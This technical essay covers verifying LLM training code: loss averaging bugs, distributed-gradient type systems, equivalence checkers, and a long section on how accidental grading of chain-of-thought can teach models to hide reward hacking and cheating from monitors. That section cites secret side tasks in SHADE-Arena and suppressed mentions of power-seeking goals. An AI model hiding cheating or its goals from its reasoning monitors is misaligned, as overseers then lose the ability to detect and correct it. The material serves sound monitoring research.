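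Researchers disagree about whether the reversed penalty is a mistake. Tang and Munos call it a bug, and contrast this with concurrent work by Yifan Zhang and colleagues, who treat it as a design choice. The code is the same in both cases, so whether it is a bug depends on what the team meant to optimise.

A specification could settle this by stating the objective and then listing each intended departure from its gradient:

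```text
objective:  mean reward - beta * KL(policy || reference), whole answers
gradient:
  reward:   score-function; importance ratio clipped to 0.8-1.2
  penalty:  gradient of KL(reference || policy), token by token
  samples:  at most 5 updates old; one importance weight per token
```

genjax.vi's labels on sampling operations are a step in this direction, although they cover only unbiased methods. For the other entries, a team could run its loss code on a policy with two possible answers, average the gradient over both, and compare the result with the declaration. In the earlier example, a penalty gradient of 1.875 would match this specification, and a gradient of 0 would reveal a bug.

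Some biases are harder to declare because they don't correspond to another objective. For a single token, using the variance-reduced estimate in the loss gives the gradient of the reversed divergence. For whole answers, Tang and Munos point out that it doesn't give even a partial gradient of any existing divergence, because it compares the models in the reversed direction but on text the policy generated. A specification can still describe that update exactly, but proving that the code follows it wouldn't show what the training minimises.

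## Is the loss averaged correctly across tokens, batches and machines?

A written objective averages the loss over a whole batch, but a GPU usually can't process a batch of long answers all at once. Training code therefore splits the batch into *micro-batches*, computes a gradient for each in turn, and adds the gradients before the optimiser takes a step. Large runs also use *data parallelism*, in which each GPU has a copy of the model, works on different examples, and then averages its gradients with those of the other GPUs. The code can combine the gradients with the wrong weights even if the loss and gradient for each micro-batch are correct.

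### A mean of two means

Suppose one micro-batch contains 10 answer tokens with a loss of 1.0 each, and another contains 90 tokens with a loss of 2.0 each. The average over all the tokens is

$$\frac{10 \times 1.0 + 90 \times 2.0}{100} = 1.9$$

Code that averages within each micro-batch and then averages the two results gets 1.5. This also distorts the gradient, because every token should have a weight of 1/100, but tokens in the short micro-batch get 1/20 and those in the long one get 1/180. A token in the short micro-batch therefore counts nine times as much as one in the long micro-batch.

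The two averages agree whenever all micro-batches have the same number of tokens. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traces the error to pretraining code, where the shortcut is harmless because developers pack text into sequences of equal length. In fine-tuning, answers differ in length and the loss mask excludes the prompts, so the shortcut gives wrong weights at almost every step. The paper reports the error in OpenRLHF, Llama-Factory and early versions of verl. verl's developers fixed it in November 2025, but the other two libraries still had it when the paper was written.

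Their repair for OpenRLHF adds up the losses on each GPU, counts the tokens on all GPUs, and divides by the total count. If GPU $k$ has a summed loss of $S_k$, there are $N$ tokens in all and $D$ GPUs, the loss on that GPU becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_k = \frac{S_k}{N} \times D$$

The factor $D$ is there because the GPUs later average their gradients instead of adding them. If two GPUs each process one of the two micro-batches, the losses are 0.2 and 3.6, which average to 1.9. A reviewer who didn't know about the later averaging could easily mistake $D$ for a bug.

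### The micro-batches that DeepSpeed dropped

The same paper reports a more damaging bug in DeepSpeed. To save GPU memory, DeepSpeed can keep the optimiser's data in the computer's main memory and update the parameters on the CPU. The gradients accumulated correctly on the GPU, but the line that copied them to the CPU was in a branch that ran only for the first micro-batch, so the optimiser never received the gradients from later micro-batches. With eight micro-batches per step, seven eighths of the examples in each step would have had no effect.

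The bug entered DeepSpeed in September 2024. It affected any library that used this option with DeepSpeed's ZeRO stage 1 or 2, including TRL, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory. Limozin and colleagues fixed it by moving one line out of the branch, and DeepSpeed's developers accepted the change.

To measure how much the bugs hurt performance, Limozin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. They used *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example answers. They fixed the bugs separately and together, ran each version three times, and averaged the scores on five mathematics tests and one test of general knowledge.

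| Training code | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 | 0.8 |
| Averaging fixed | 49.1 | 0.9 |
| Optimiser fixed | 53.4 | 0.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 | 0.2 |
| verl, an independent implementation | 53.8 | 0.1 |

This is strong evidence that the DeepSpeed bug mattered. The evidence for the averaging bug is much weaker, because a gain of 0.6 or 0.8 points is small compared with the variation between runs, and each version had only three runs. The averaging bug had a clearer effect on the loss curve, making it jump around from step to step. The DeepSpeed bug shifted the loss curve's average level and made the gradients look much too small. Someone with a correct curve for comparison could have noticed both bugs, but either curve on its own could look like normal training.

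### How weak baselines misled a series of papers

Reasoning models usually go through SFT first and reinforcement learning afterwards. Several research groups proposed *mixed-policy* methods, which combine the two, and reported better results than the usual sequence. Many of these comparisons used faulty SFT baselines. The LUFFY paper trained its SFT baseline with OpenRLHF and DeepSpeed, and the later Prefix-RFT paper reused LUFFY's baseline scores. The mixed-policy methods ran on verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed, so the optimiser bug lowered only the baseline scores.

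With correct code, SFT alone averaged 52.2 on six mathematics tests, above the published scores of LUFFY (50.1) and Prefix-RFT (51.8) but below those of two other mixed-policy methods, HPT (52.7) and SRFT (53.2). SFT followed by reinforcement learning reached 57.0, or 55.6 with 50 reinforcement learning steps instead of 500. On Llama-3.1-8B, the full SFT and reinforcement learning sequence scored 43.7, against 21.5 for the best mixed-policy method. SRFT kept its lead on tests outside mathematics, with 62.5 against 59.9.

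The error may also explain why earlier papers reported that Llama couldn't follow the full system prompt, and used a simpler one. After correct SFT, Llama followed the full prompt without trouble, so Limozin and colleagues suspect that the earlier models were undertrained.

Limozin and colleagues conclude that the reported gains came from weak baselines. This is well supported for LUFFY and Prefix-RFT. It is less certain for ReLIFT, whose developers used Llama-Factory but haven't released their settings, and for HPT, whose paper gives few details of its SFT stage. SRFT's baseline was weak for a different reason, a learning rate ten times lower. When Limozin and colleagues reproduced that baseline with correct code, it scored 48.3, the same as the baseline with both bugs, so a proof that the code computes the right loss would not have fixed that comparison. They also did not test whether mixed-policy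 training would help a model that had already gone through correct SFT.

### When dividing by length is a choice

If every micro-batch holds a single answer, the mean of means gives each answer equal weight, whatever its length. The original formula for GRPO does this on purpose. For a group of $G$ answers, where answer $i$ has $n_i$ tokens and $\ell_{i,t}$ is the loss on its token $t$, the formula takes the average loss $m_i$ within each answer and then averages across answers:

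$$\frac{m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_G}{G}, \qquad m_i = \frac{\ell_{i,1} + \ell_{i,2} + \dots + \ell_{i,n_i}}{n_i}$$

Zichen Liu and colleagues objected to this division by length in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). If two wrong answers have the same negative advantage, but one has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000, each token of the longer answer is penalized a tenth as much, so the policy can learn to write longer wrong answers. Among correct answers, the tokens of shorter ones are reinforced more strongly. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, removes both the division by length and GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards.

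If the specification is to maximise the expected reward, Liu and colleagues are right that the loss shouldn't be divided by the answer's length. The score-function formula weights every token in an answer by the answer's advantage, regardless of length. But a team may want each answer to have a similar influence on the update, so that a few very long ones don't dominate, and GRPO's formula is a reasonable way to specify that. Liu and colleagues also found the division in open-source code for PPO. PPO's published objective doesn't include it, so it is an objective bug there, though code for the original GRPO would be wrong without it.

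The same question arises for SFT. Limozin and colleagues call the mean of means a bug because the standard SFT loss averages over all answer tokens. A team that wanted every example to count equally would have to write a different objective, and OpenRLHF's code would implement that objective correctly if each micro-batch held one answer.

In DPO, the log-ratio of an answer is a sum over its tokens, because the derivation uses the probability of the whole answer. A log-ratio of +2 over 10 tokens becomes +0.2 if the code averages instead. SimPO, a related method from 2024, deliberately uses an average log-probability. So a specification has to define what the code divides by and which tokens and machines it counts.

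### Types for sums, means and partial results

Two means can't be combined correctly without their counts. A small class can keep the information together:

```python
from __future__ import annotations
from dataclasses import dataclass
from torch import Tensor

@dataclass(frozen=True)
class TokenLoss:
    total: Tensor
    count: Tensor

    def __add__(self, other: TokenLoss) -> TokenLoss:
        return TokenLoss(
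            self.total + other.total,
            self.count + other.count,
        )

    def mean(self) -> Tensor:
        return self.total / self.count
```

The two micro-batches in the example have a combined total of 190 and a combined count of 100, so `mean` returns 1.9. If the function that combines micro-batches accepts only `TokenLoss` values, nobody can pass it a mean by accident. Real training code can't wait until the end to divide, because it computes each micro-batch's gradient before loading the next, but it can get the total count from the loss masks beforehand and divide each micro-batch's sum by that count.

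In multi-GPU training, every GPU runs the same program, but the variable `loss` can hold a different number on each. That number may be the complete loss or only one GPU's contribution to a sum. Ordinary tensor types don't distinguish these cases.

In a JAX mode called `shard_map`, programmers write the communication between GPUs themselves, and the type system records whether each value is *varying* (possibly different across a group of GPUs) or *invariant* (the same on all of them). If a program sums data split across GPUs, omits the step that combines the results, and declares the output identical everywhere, JAX reports an error, as ezyang (the blog name of PyTorch developer Edward Yang) explains. Programmers can switch off this check with one argument. JAX also has an *unreduced* type for values that still need to be summed across GPUs. According to *The JAX sharding type system* (ezyang,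 2026), this type dates from about June 2025 and was still missing from JAX's public documentation at the start of 2026.

PyTorch now has a counterpart called spmd_types. Pawakapan (2026), in *SPMD types in TorchTitan*, announced in August that TorchTitan, PyTorch's framework for training large models, uses it by default. It gives a value one of four basic types for each group of GPUs, and the type of the value fixes the type of its gradient:

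| Type | Meaning | Type of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Replicate | Same value on every GPU, with separately computed gradients | Partial |
| Invariant | Same value and same computation on every GPU | Invariant |
| Varying | Values may differ between GPUs | Varying |
| Partial | Contributions that still need to be summed | Replicate |

DTensor, PyTorch's older system for distributed tensors, sets the layout of a gradient separately from the layout of the value, so a sum can happen in an unexpected place during the backward pass (which computes the gradients). In spmd_types, the programmer's choice in the forward pass determines the communication in the backward pass. Developers use the spmd_types checker during development and turn it off in production, where the program runs on plain tensors. The checker can also simulate a group of GPUs on one machine.

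These types can catch a mean of means across GPUs if the programmer declares both the summed loss and the token count as partial. According to ezyang, an operation can keep a sum pending only if it is linear, meaning that $f(x+y) = f(x)+f(y)$. Dividing one partial value by another isn't linear. In the example, $10/10 + 180/90$ is 3, but $(10+180)/(10+90)$ is 1.9. A checker that enforces this rule must therefore reject the division until the program has summed the token counts. Dividing each GPU's partial loss by the total count is linear, so the checker can allow it, and the results add up to the correct mean, $10/100 + 180/100 = 1.9$. If the programmer instead declares the loss and token count as varying, both the division and the averaging of the two results are legal, so the checker misses the bug.

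This system describes only differences between GPUs, so it doesn't cover micro-batches that run one after another on the same GPU. The `TokenLoss` class does cover them. Neither approach would have caught the DeepSpeed bug, because the accumulated gradient on the GPU had the correct value and type, but the program didn't copy it.

### The gradient that was eight times too large

The DeepSeek-V4-Flash bug, in which the code summed a gradient twice over eight GPUs, is a better example of where distributed types could help. The run used *tensor parallelism*, which splits each layer's work over several GPUs, and the affected weights were small ones that rescale the attention queries. According to Wen and colleagues, the second sum was an *all-reduce*, which sums a value over all GPUs and gives every GPU the result. If each GPU contributes 1, the first sum correctly leaves 8 on every GPU, and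 the second leaves 64.

PyPI's *spmd_types*, the package's description page, shows how a program declares an all-reduce. Written in that form, the bug looks like this:

```python
grad = spmd.all_reduce(grad, tp, src=spmd.P, dst=spmd.R)
grad = spmd.all_reduce(grad, tp, src=spmd.P, dst=spmd.R)
```

The first line turns a partial value (`P`) into a replicated one (`R`). The second line declares that its input is partial, but the input is now replicated, so the checker reports an error.

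In real code the two sums would rarely be next to each other. A layer may sum the gradient itself or leave that to the framework code that synchronises gradients before the optimiser step, and this kind of bug occurs when both do it. Declaring the weight's type determines which of them should perform the sum. An invariant weight's gradient is also invariant and needs no further sum, while a replicated weight's gradient is partial and needs exactly one. TorchTitan passes these types to the code that synchronises gradients, which uses them to determine which sums to perform.

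The types would therefore probably have caught this bug if both sums had gone through spmd_types. They would have missed it if one sum was an ordinary PyTorch all-reduce inside a hand-written backward function, because the checker examines calls in the forward pass. They could also have missed it if a programmer had mislabeled the finished gradient as varying, since an all-reduce accepts varying values.

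A correct layout doesn't guarantee correct numbers either. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), which describes a training system for Huawei's Ascend chips, makes this point about its own layout checker. The system's developers added a test that runs one training step in both checking and production modes and compares the gradients.

### Proving that a parallel plan computes the same thing

Equivalence checkers compare the whole distributed computation with a single-GPU version of it. The single-GPU version is much easier to read and can serve as the specification, even when the model is too large for any single GPU to run.

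*TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) checks one complete training step, including the forward and backward passes of all micro-batches and the gradient sums. It works on the *execution plan*, a graph of every operation that each GPU will perform. It takes the single-GPU plan and the distributed plan from nnScaler, a training framework, and replaces the numbers in both with symbols that stand for arbitrary real numbers. A record of how nnScaler split each tensor shows which pieces should add up to or join into each original tensor. The solver Z3 then tries to prove that they do for every possible input. For the gradient that was summed twice, Z3 would have to prove that $8g = g$, and any nonzero $g$ is a counterexample.

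Two simplifications make this feasible for large models. First, the tool cuts the plans into short stages, proves each stage separately, and chains the results. Second, it shrinks the tensors. Every entry in a matrix product comes from the same formula applied to different numbers, so a small matrix can stand for a large one as long as each entry still sums at least two terms. Lu and colleagues prove that equivalence at the small size implies equivalence at full size.

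On a 32-core machine with 1.34 terabytes of memory, the proof took about 12 minutes for a plan for running the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 512 GPUs. It took eight hours for the 405-billion-parameter model on 8,192 GPUs and nine hours for DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048. This is little compute compared with weeks of training on thousands of GPUs.

Lu and colleagues also recreated 14 real bugs from Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed and nnScaler, in plans for eight GPUs. The tool detected each one within a minute. Because the researchers chose bugs from categories the method covers, the result shows that it works within its scope, but doesn't give a detection rate for training bugs in general. The tool also found a previously unknown bug in nnScaler's example code. When several GPUs shared a long text, each treated its piece as the beginning.

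Entangle, the tool presented in *It Takes Two to Entangle* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), looks for a way to reconstruct the single-GPU outputs from the distributed ones using only rearrangement and sums across GPUs. This is a weaker requirement than equality. The tool searches one operation at a time, rewriting expressions with known rules. One such rule is that multiplying two halves of a matrix separately and joining the results gives the same answer as multiplying the whole. If the search fails, Entangle reports the operation where it stopped.

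One of the bugs Wang and colleagues describe was in a training objective at ByteDance. Models with many expert subnetworks often have an extra loss term that penalises sending too much work to the same experts. With $T$ GPUs in a tensor-parallel group, a later step adds up $T$ copies of this term's gradient, so the code has to divide the term by $T$ first. The code omitted this division, which made the penalty $T$ times too strong. Entangle reports an error because rearranging and adding can't undo the extra factor of $T$. Entangle also caught wrong scaling in the gradient accumulation of Hugging Face's Transformers library, which Wang and colleagues reproduced with a small regression model.

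A missing sum is harder for Entangle to catch. If the code never adds up the GPUs' contributions to a gradient, the basic check can still pass because adding them would recover the correct gradient, even though the optimiser uses the wrong values. The user therefore has to state how the outputs should correspond. Wang and colleagues needed such statements for three of the nine bugs they reproduced, and all three were missing sums.

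Entangle took between 10 and 245 seconds to check models including GPT and Llama 3, with up to eight layers and eight-way parallelism. For every model except ByteDance's, the timing runs covered only the forward pass, because the tool that extracts PyTorch's graphs doesn't connect the forward and backward passes. Entangle may raise false alarms when the two versions perform operations in a different order, but Wang and colleagues encountered none.

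### What the equivalence proofs leave out

Lu and colleagues reason about exact real numbers, so their proof doesn't cover rounding errors. They also assume that the GPU code for each operation, the communication libraries and the handling of memory buffers are correct. The DeepSpeed bug was a failure to copy a buffer, and Lu and colleagues list partially updated gradient buffers among the errors their method doesn't cover. DeepSpeed and Megatron-LM don't produce the kind of plan TrainVerify needs, so applying it to them would also require extracting the graphs and matching up the tensors.

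Some differences between the plans are intentional. DeepSeek-V3, for example, limits which machines a token's experts can be on, to reduce communication. Users can tell TrainVerify to replace such a shortcut with the exact computation during the check. The proof then applies to the exact version, and the shortcut's effect on training must still be tested experimentally.

A more basic limit is that both plans come from the same model code. If that code averages the loss within each micro-batch, and the single-GPU plan uses the same micro-batches, both plans compute 1.5 in the opening example and the proof succeeds. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025) therefore goes too far in claiming that software bugs can be ruled out when a verified model performs badly. Finding an error in the shared code requires comparing it with an independently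 written loss, as Limozin and colleagues did when they checked OpenRLHF against verl. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) addresses proofs for this kind of comparison, between versions of a model in different frameworks.

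## Can types keep the reward from reading what it should not?

A reward can have the right sign, gradient and average and still depend on information that its developers meant to exclude. The best-documented example is the *chain of thought*, the private reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Developers read this text for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* describes a test in which GPT-4o monitored a frontier reasoning model during training for *reward hacking*, or getting a high score by cheating. GPT-4o did much better when it could read the reasoning than when it had only the model's actions and outputs.

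Some developers therefore don't want the reward to depend on the reasoning text. Suppose a policy attempts a coding task twice and cheats the same way both times, but its reasoning reveals the cheating only in the first attempt. A grader that reads only the answers misses both cheats and gives each attempt a reward of 1. A grader that also reads the reasoning gives the attempts 0 and 1. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the advantages are both zero with the first grader, but −0.5 and +0.5 with the second. Training with the second grader therefore makes the policy more likely to cheat without revealing it in its reasoning.

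Policy training still reinforces reasoning that leads to well-rewarded answers, even when the grader can't see that reasoning. The requirement is only that the reasoning text must not change the reward for a given answer.

### How the reasoning reached the graders

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) reports that a technical error gave reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. These episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases a reward model read the reasoning. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

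*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes an earlier, separate error of this kind in Opus 4.6. It let graders see the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Graders also saw Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this. A type checker could not have prevented the Opus 4 case, because nobody had stated the requirement.

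In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gave new estimates of 5.1% for Mythos Preview and between 0.2% and 2.7% for five other models, including the newer Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (quoted in thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). These figures count exposed episodes that went into training, which may be why the share for Mythos Preview is lower than in April. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had believed almost all the leaks were gone and then found more.

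OpenAI had the same problem. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI built a system to detect training on the chain of thought, ran it on past training runs, and found that some graders' inputs had included the chain of thought (graders are language models that score transcripts). For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes.

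### Did the exposure do harm?

Anthropic's April evidence compares Mythos Preview with earlier models, not with a copy trained without the error. In SHADE-Arena, a test that gives a model a secret side task to complete without detection, the success rate on transcripts with long chains of thought rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. This suggests that Mythos Preview has somewhat more control over what its reasoning reveals. The exposure could have caused this, but so could the model's much greater general ability. When Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, its performance didn't suffer, so it probably wasn't hiding information in the wording. According to thezvi's summary, Anthropic believed by August that the exposure had substantially damaged its ability to monitor Mythos Preview through its reasoning, though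 it saw no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful.

OpenAI's evidence is more reassuring. Giving graders access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on their scores. A score for how well the reasoning supports monitoring stayed fairly constant through the affected training, and was also unaffected when OpenAI reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant. OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately graded the reasoning, all but one with more affected samples than any released model. The properties of the reasoning that OpenAI studied did not change substantially.

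Redwood Research's reviewer found that this removed about 80% of the concern raised by the news. The remaining doubt is about effects too small for these measurements to detect but large enough to matter over a very long training run. Suppose the policy mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader marks down only those episodes. The policy could learn to stop mentioning such goals without changing the monitoring score.

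The review gives the share of such episodes as 1.5% × 0.1% = 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, but the product is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, or 15 episodes in a million. If the run had ten trillion tokens, as the reviewer guesses, these episodes would still contain about 150 million tokens. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they consider the scenario unlikely but couldn't share the reason.

The reviewer thinks there is perhaps a 3% chance that the training suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or something similarly concerning. Even then, the model's reasoning would probably reveal an attempt to do damage, but developers would lose earlier evidence that the model had bad goals.

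### Noninterference

Security researchers have studied this kind of requirement for decades. As *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014) recounts, Goguen and Meseguer introduced *noninterference* to define when a system protects a sensitive input from untrusted users. Volpano and Smith, in *A Type-Based Approach to Program Security*, state it for programs whose inputs and outputs have security levels: changing only the higher-level inputs can never change a lower-level output. For a reward $R$ that depends on a prompt $x$, an answer $y$ and reasoning $c$, this means

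$$R(x,y,c) = R(x,y,c') \quad \text{for all } x,\ y,\ c \text{ and } c'$$

A language model grader may give the same text different scores, so this equation can fail even if the grader never receives the reasoning. The *probabilistic* version requires only that changing the reasoning does not change the probability of any possible score. *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (2023) applies this version to machine-learning components to guarantee that documents a user may not read do not affect that user's output.

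*A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis* (Volpano, Smith and Irvine, 1996) shows how a type checker can enforce noninterference. It builds on an analysis that Dorothy Denning developed in the 1970s. Every variable is *low* (public) or *high* (protected), and an expression is high if it contains any high variable. In a reward function, the prompt, answer and reward are low and the reasoning is high.

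Two rules prevent leaks. A program can't assign a high expression to a low variable, and inside a branch with a high condition, it can't assign anything to a low variable. The second rule is needed because of code like this:

```python
if "special-case the tests" in reasoning:
    reward = 0.0
else:
    reward = 1.0
```

Both assignments use constants, but the reward still reveals something about the reasoning. This is an *implicit flow*.

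The proof compares two runs of an accepted program that start with the same values in the low variables but different reasoning. Any assignment to a low variable uses only low variables, so it gives the same result in both runs. The runs take the same path at a branch with a low condition and may take different paths at one with a high condition, but in that case neither path changes a low variable. By induction over the program's steps, if both runs finish, they end with the same values in the low variables, including the reward.

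Information may still flow from low to high, so a monitor can read the answer and the reasoning together as long as its output stays protected.

### A typed reward interface

Python's type checkers have no such rules built in. Smith, in *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis*, names two mature systems that do, Jif for Java and Flow Caml for a functional language, and Ghosal (2021), in *Pifthon*, presents an analyser for a dialect of Python. Ordinary Python can approximate the rules with a wrapper type that has a phantom label:

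```python
from collections.abc import Callable
from dataclasses import dataclass
from typing import NoReturn

class Protected: ...
class Visible(Protected): ...

@dataclass(frozen=True)
class Labeled[L, T]:
    _raw: T

    def __bool__(self) -> NoReturn:
        raise TypeError("cannot branch on a labeled value")

@dataclass(frozen=True)
class Episode:
    prompt: Labeled[Visible, str]
    reasoning: Labeled[Protected, str]
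    answer: Labeled[Visible, str]

def combine[L, A, B, C](
    f: Callable[[A, B], C],
    a: Labeled[L, A],
    b: Labeled[L, B],
) -> Labeled[L, C]:
    return Labeled(f(a._raw, b._raw))

def submit_reward(score: Labeled[Visible, float]) -> float:
    return score._raw
```

`Visible` is a subclass of `Protected`, so visible values can go wherever protected ones can, but not the reverse. Environment code computes with labelled values through `combine`. If both inputs are visible, the result is visible. If either is protected, the only label that fits both is `Protected`, and the result carries it. The training loop takes rewards only from `submit_reward`, which accepts only visible scores:

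```python
good = combine(grade, ep.prompt, ep.answer)
bad = combine(grade, ep.prompt, ep.reasoning)
submit_reward(good)
submit_reward(bad)    # type error
```

An `if` statement on a labelled value raises an error at run time, which blocks the implicit flow above.

The checker would also reject a penalty on the total number of tokens, because the length of the reasoning is protected too. A team may well want such a penalty, and could allow it by writing a small function that releases only the length. Security researchers call this *declassification*. Training could then shorten the reasoning and might remove some admissions, but it wouldn't favour one wording over another of the same length. Smith warns that declassification is risky and depends on trusting the programmer. Here it would at least give reviewers a short list of exceptions to examine.

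Typing rules of this kind catch every leak of the kinds they cover, but they also reject many safe programs, as *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) points out. For example, a programmer might compute a reward from the reasoning and then overwrite it with one computed from the answer. The final reward is safe, but the rules of Volpano and colleagues forbid the first assignment. Ghosal blames poor precision and usability for the limited adoption of such tools.

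The Python version also has gaps that a real information-flow language would close. As with the typed DPO loss, code can bypass the labels by reading the raw value. Exceptions can also leak information, which Smith discusses at length. If `f` crashes on certain reasoning and the training loop drops failed episodes, the reasoning has affected training without affecting any reward.

It is often simpler to give the reward code an object with no `reasoning` field. Smith objects to relying on access control because a program with a legitimate need for secret data can still pass it on, but most reward functions don't need the reasoning. Labels are worth the extra trouble mainly where the same code runs both the grader and a monitor, or where the reward needs something like the length of the reasoning.

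### Changing only the reasoning

Redwood Research suggests a run-time test that changes only the reasoning in random episodes and checks whether the reward changes. This tests directly for noninterference as it is defined, and it works on existing code in any language. If the reward changes by more than the grader's usual variation, this shows that the reasoning has an effect. Finding no such change is weaker evidence that the reasoning has no effect, because a grader may react only to certain content, such as an admission of cheating, so the replacement texts should include some admissions.

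Random variation in the scores makes small effects hard to find. Redwood Research's reviewer imagines a grader that mostly ignores the reasoning, but 1% of the time the reasoning shifts its score by one point out of ten. If the shift is always in the same direction, the average score changes by 0.01 points. If scores for the same text have a standard deviation of one point, a test would need about 157,000 gradings of each version for an 80% chance of detecting that change at the 5% significance level.

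Comparing the grader's inputs instead of its scores avoids this problem. If the program sends the grader identical text before and after the change, the reasoning can't be affecting the score, however noisy the grader is. This check needs only one comparison per episode and no calls to the grader.

Either form of the test covers only the code that runs. For example, an environment might normally extract the answer but send the whole transcript to the grader when extraction fails. A test that uses only episodes with well-formed answers would miss this leak, while a type checker examines both branches.

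### Auditing a sample

A person can also read a random sample of the inputs to the reward code. Redwood Research estimates that 100 samples would probably have revealed the 8% exposure, provided the reader knew that the reasoning shouldn't be there. The chance of finding at least one exposed episode at that rate is $1 - 0.92^{100}$, or 99.98%. It is much lower for some of the models in Anthropic's August estimates:

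| Model | Estimated exposure | Chance that 100 samples include an exposed episode |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 5.1% | 99.5% |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% |
| Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% |

For the earlier Opus 4.6 error, which exposed fewer than 0.01% of samples, the chance of finding it is below 1%. Finding it with 95% probability would take at least 30,000 samples.

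Redwood Research estimates that noticing the problem in the 4.6 models should have taken a few person-hours, and that a process to catch faulty environments fairly reliably before training would take a couple of person-weeks. If the August figure is right, the first estimate is too optimistic for Opus 4.6. But the figures are lower bounds, so the chances of noticing the problem may be better. According to a news report on Webull, Anthropic's new controls aim to keep exposure below 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, an audit would need about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of finding an exposed episode.

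Sampling by environment is more efficient. If one environment in 1,000 exposes the reasoning in every episode, checking one episode from each environment will find that environment. Redwood Research also suggests focusing some of the audit on especially influential parts of training, such as the end.

### What the labels can't protect

Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's errors arose because many groups built environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. A typed interface helps only if every environment has to use it, since a group that reads raw transcripts from a file bypasses it. The natural place for it is the shared code that delivers episodes to the environments.

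Many graders take a single string containing the whole conversation. If that string includes the reasoning, it should be labeled `Protected`, and the checker then rejects every reward computed from it. Someone has to write a function that splits the string and labels the pieces, which the checker must assume is correct. If the function looks for an end-of-reasoning marker and the model leaves the marker out, the reasoning may end up in the answer with the label `Visible`. Anthropic's April account doesn't give the location of its error, so it isn't clear whether labels would have caught it or whether it was in code that the checker would have had to assume was correct.

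The model can also repeat its reasoning in the answer. Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt notes that Anthropic's models don't distinguish strongly between reasoning and answer, and sometimes do their thinking in the visible output. The reward is allowed to read that output, so a grader that penalises an admission there still satisfies noninterference.

Training pressure on a model's answers can spread to its private reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes two mechanisms. First, answers and reasoning tend to mention the same things, so penalising a topic in answers also makes it rarer in the reasoning. Second, the same weights produce both texts, so a habit learned in one can carry over to the other. A model penalised for mentioning cheating in its answers may stop mentioning it in its reasoning but continue to cheat.

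Redwood Research's reviewer considers it very plausible that this spillover and training new models on older models' outputs affect monitoring more than the small accidental exposures at OpenAI do. Greenblatt has a similar view of Anthropic. He guesses that its models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, largely because training has in effect penalised it, but that the accidental exposures aren't the main cause.

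## Can a preference loss be derived from a formal specification?

The tools described so far check a handwritten loss. Another approach is to write a logical statement of what should hold and have a program compile it into a loss. Richardson and colleagues did this for preference training. They also did the reverse, recovering the logical statements behind losses that people already use.

### From a rule to a loss

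A natural rule for a preference pair is "if the rejected answer is valid according to the model, the preferred answer should be too". Richardson and colleagues turn such rules into losses by building on *semantic loss*, which *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) introduced to train neural networks on known rules. Semantic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the rule holds.

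To find that probability, one lists every combination of true and false. Suppose the model gives the preferred answer a probability of $w = 0.3$ and the rejected answer $l = 0.6$, and we treat each number as the probability that the answer is valid. Whole answers normally have far smaller probabilities, but taking the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, as Richardson and colleagues did in their experiments, gives numbers like these.

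| Preferred answer valid? | Rejected answer valid? | Probability | Does the rule hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | Yes |
| Yes | No | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | Yes |
| No | Yes | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | No |
| No | No | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | Yes |

The three cases where the rule holds have a total probability of 0.58, so the loss is $-\log 0.58$, or about 0.54. Logicians call this sum *weighted model counting*. The number of cases doubles with each added statement, and *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* notes that large problems need special techniques for this reason. A preference pair needs only two statements, or four with a reference policy.

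### Deriving CPO and DPO

The simplest relative of DPO is CPO, which has no reference policy. With $\beta = 1$, its core loss is

$$-\log \sigma(\log w - \log l) = -\log \frac{w}{w+l}$$

In the example this is $-\log(1/3)$, or about 1.10. A semantic loss would have this value only if its rule held with probability 1/3, but none of the 16 possible selections of rows from the table adds up to 1/3. Richardson and colleagues prove that, in general, no single rule about these two statements gives CPO.

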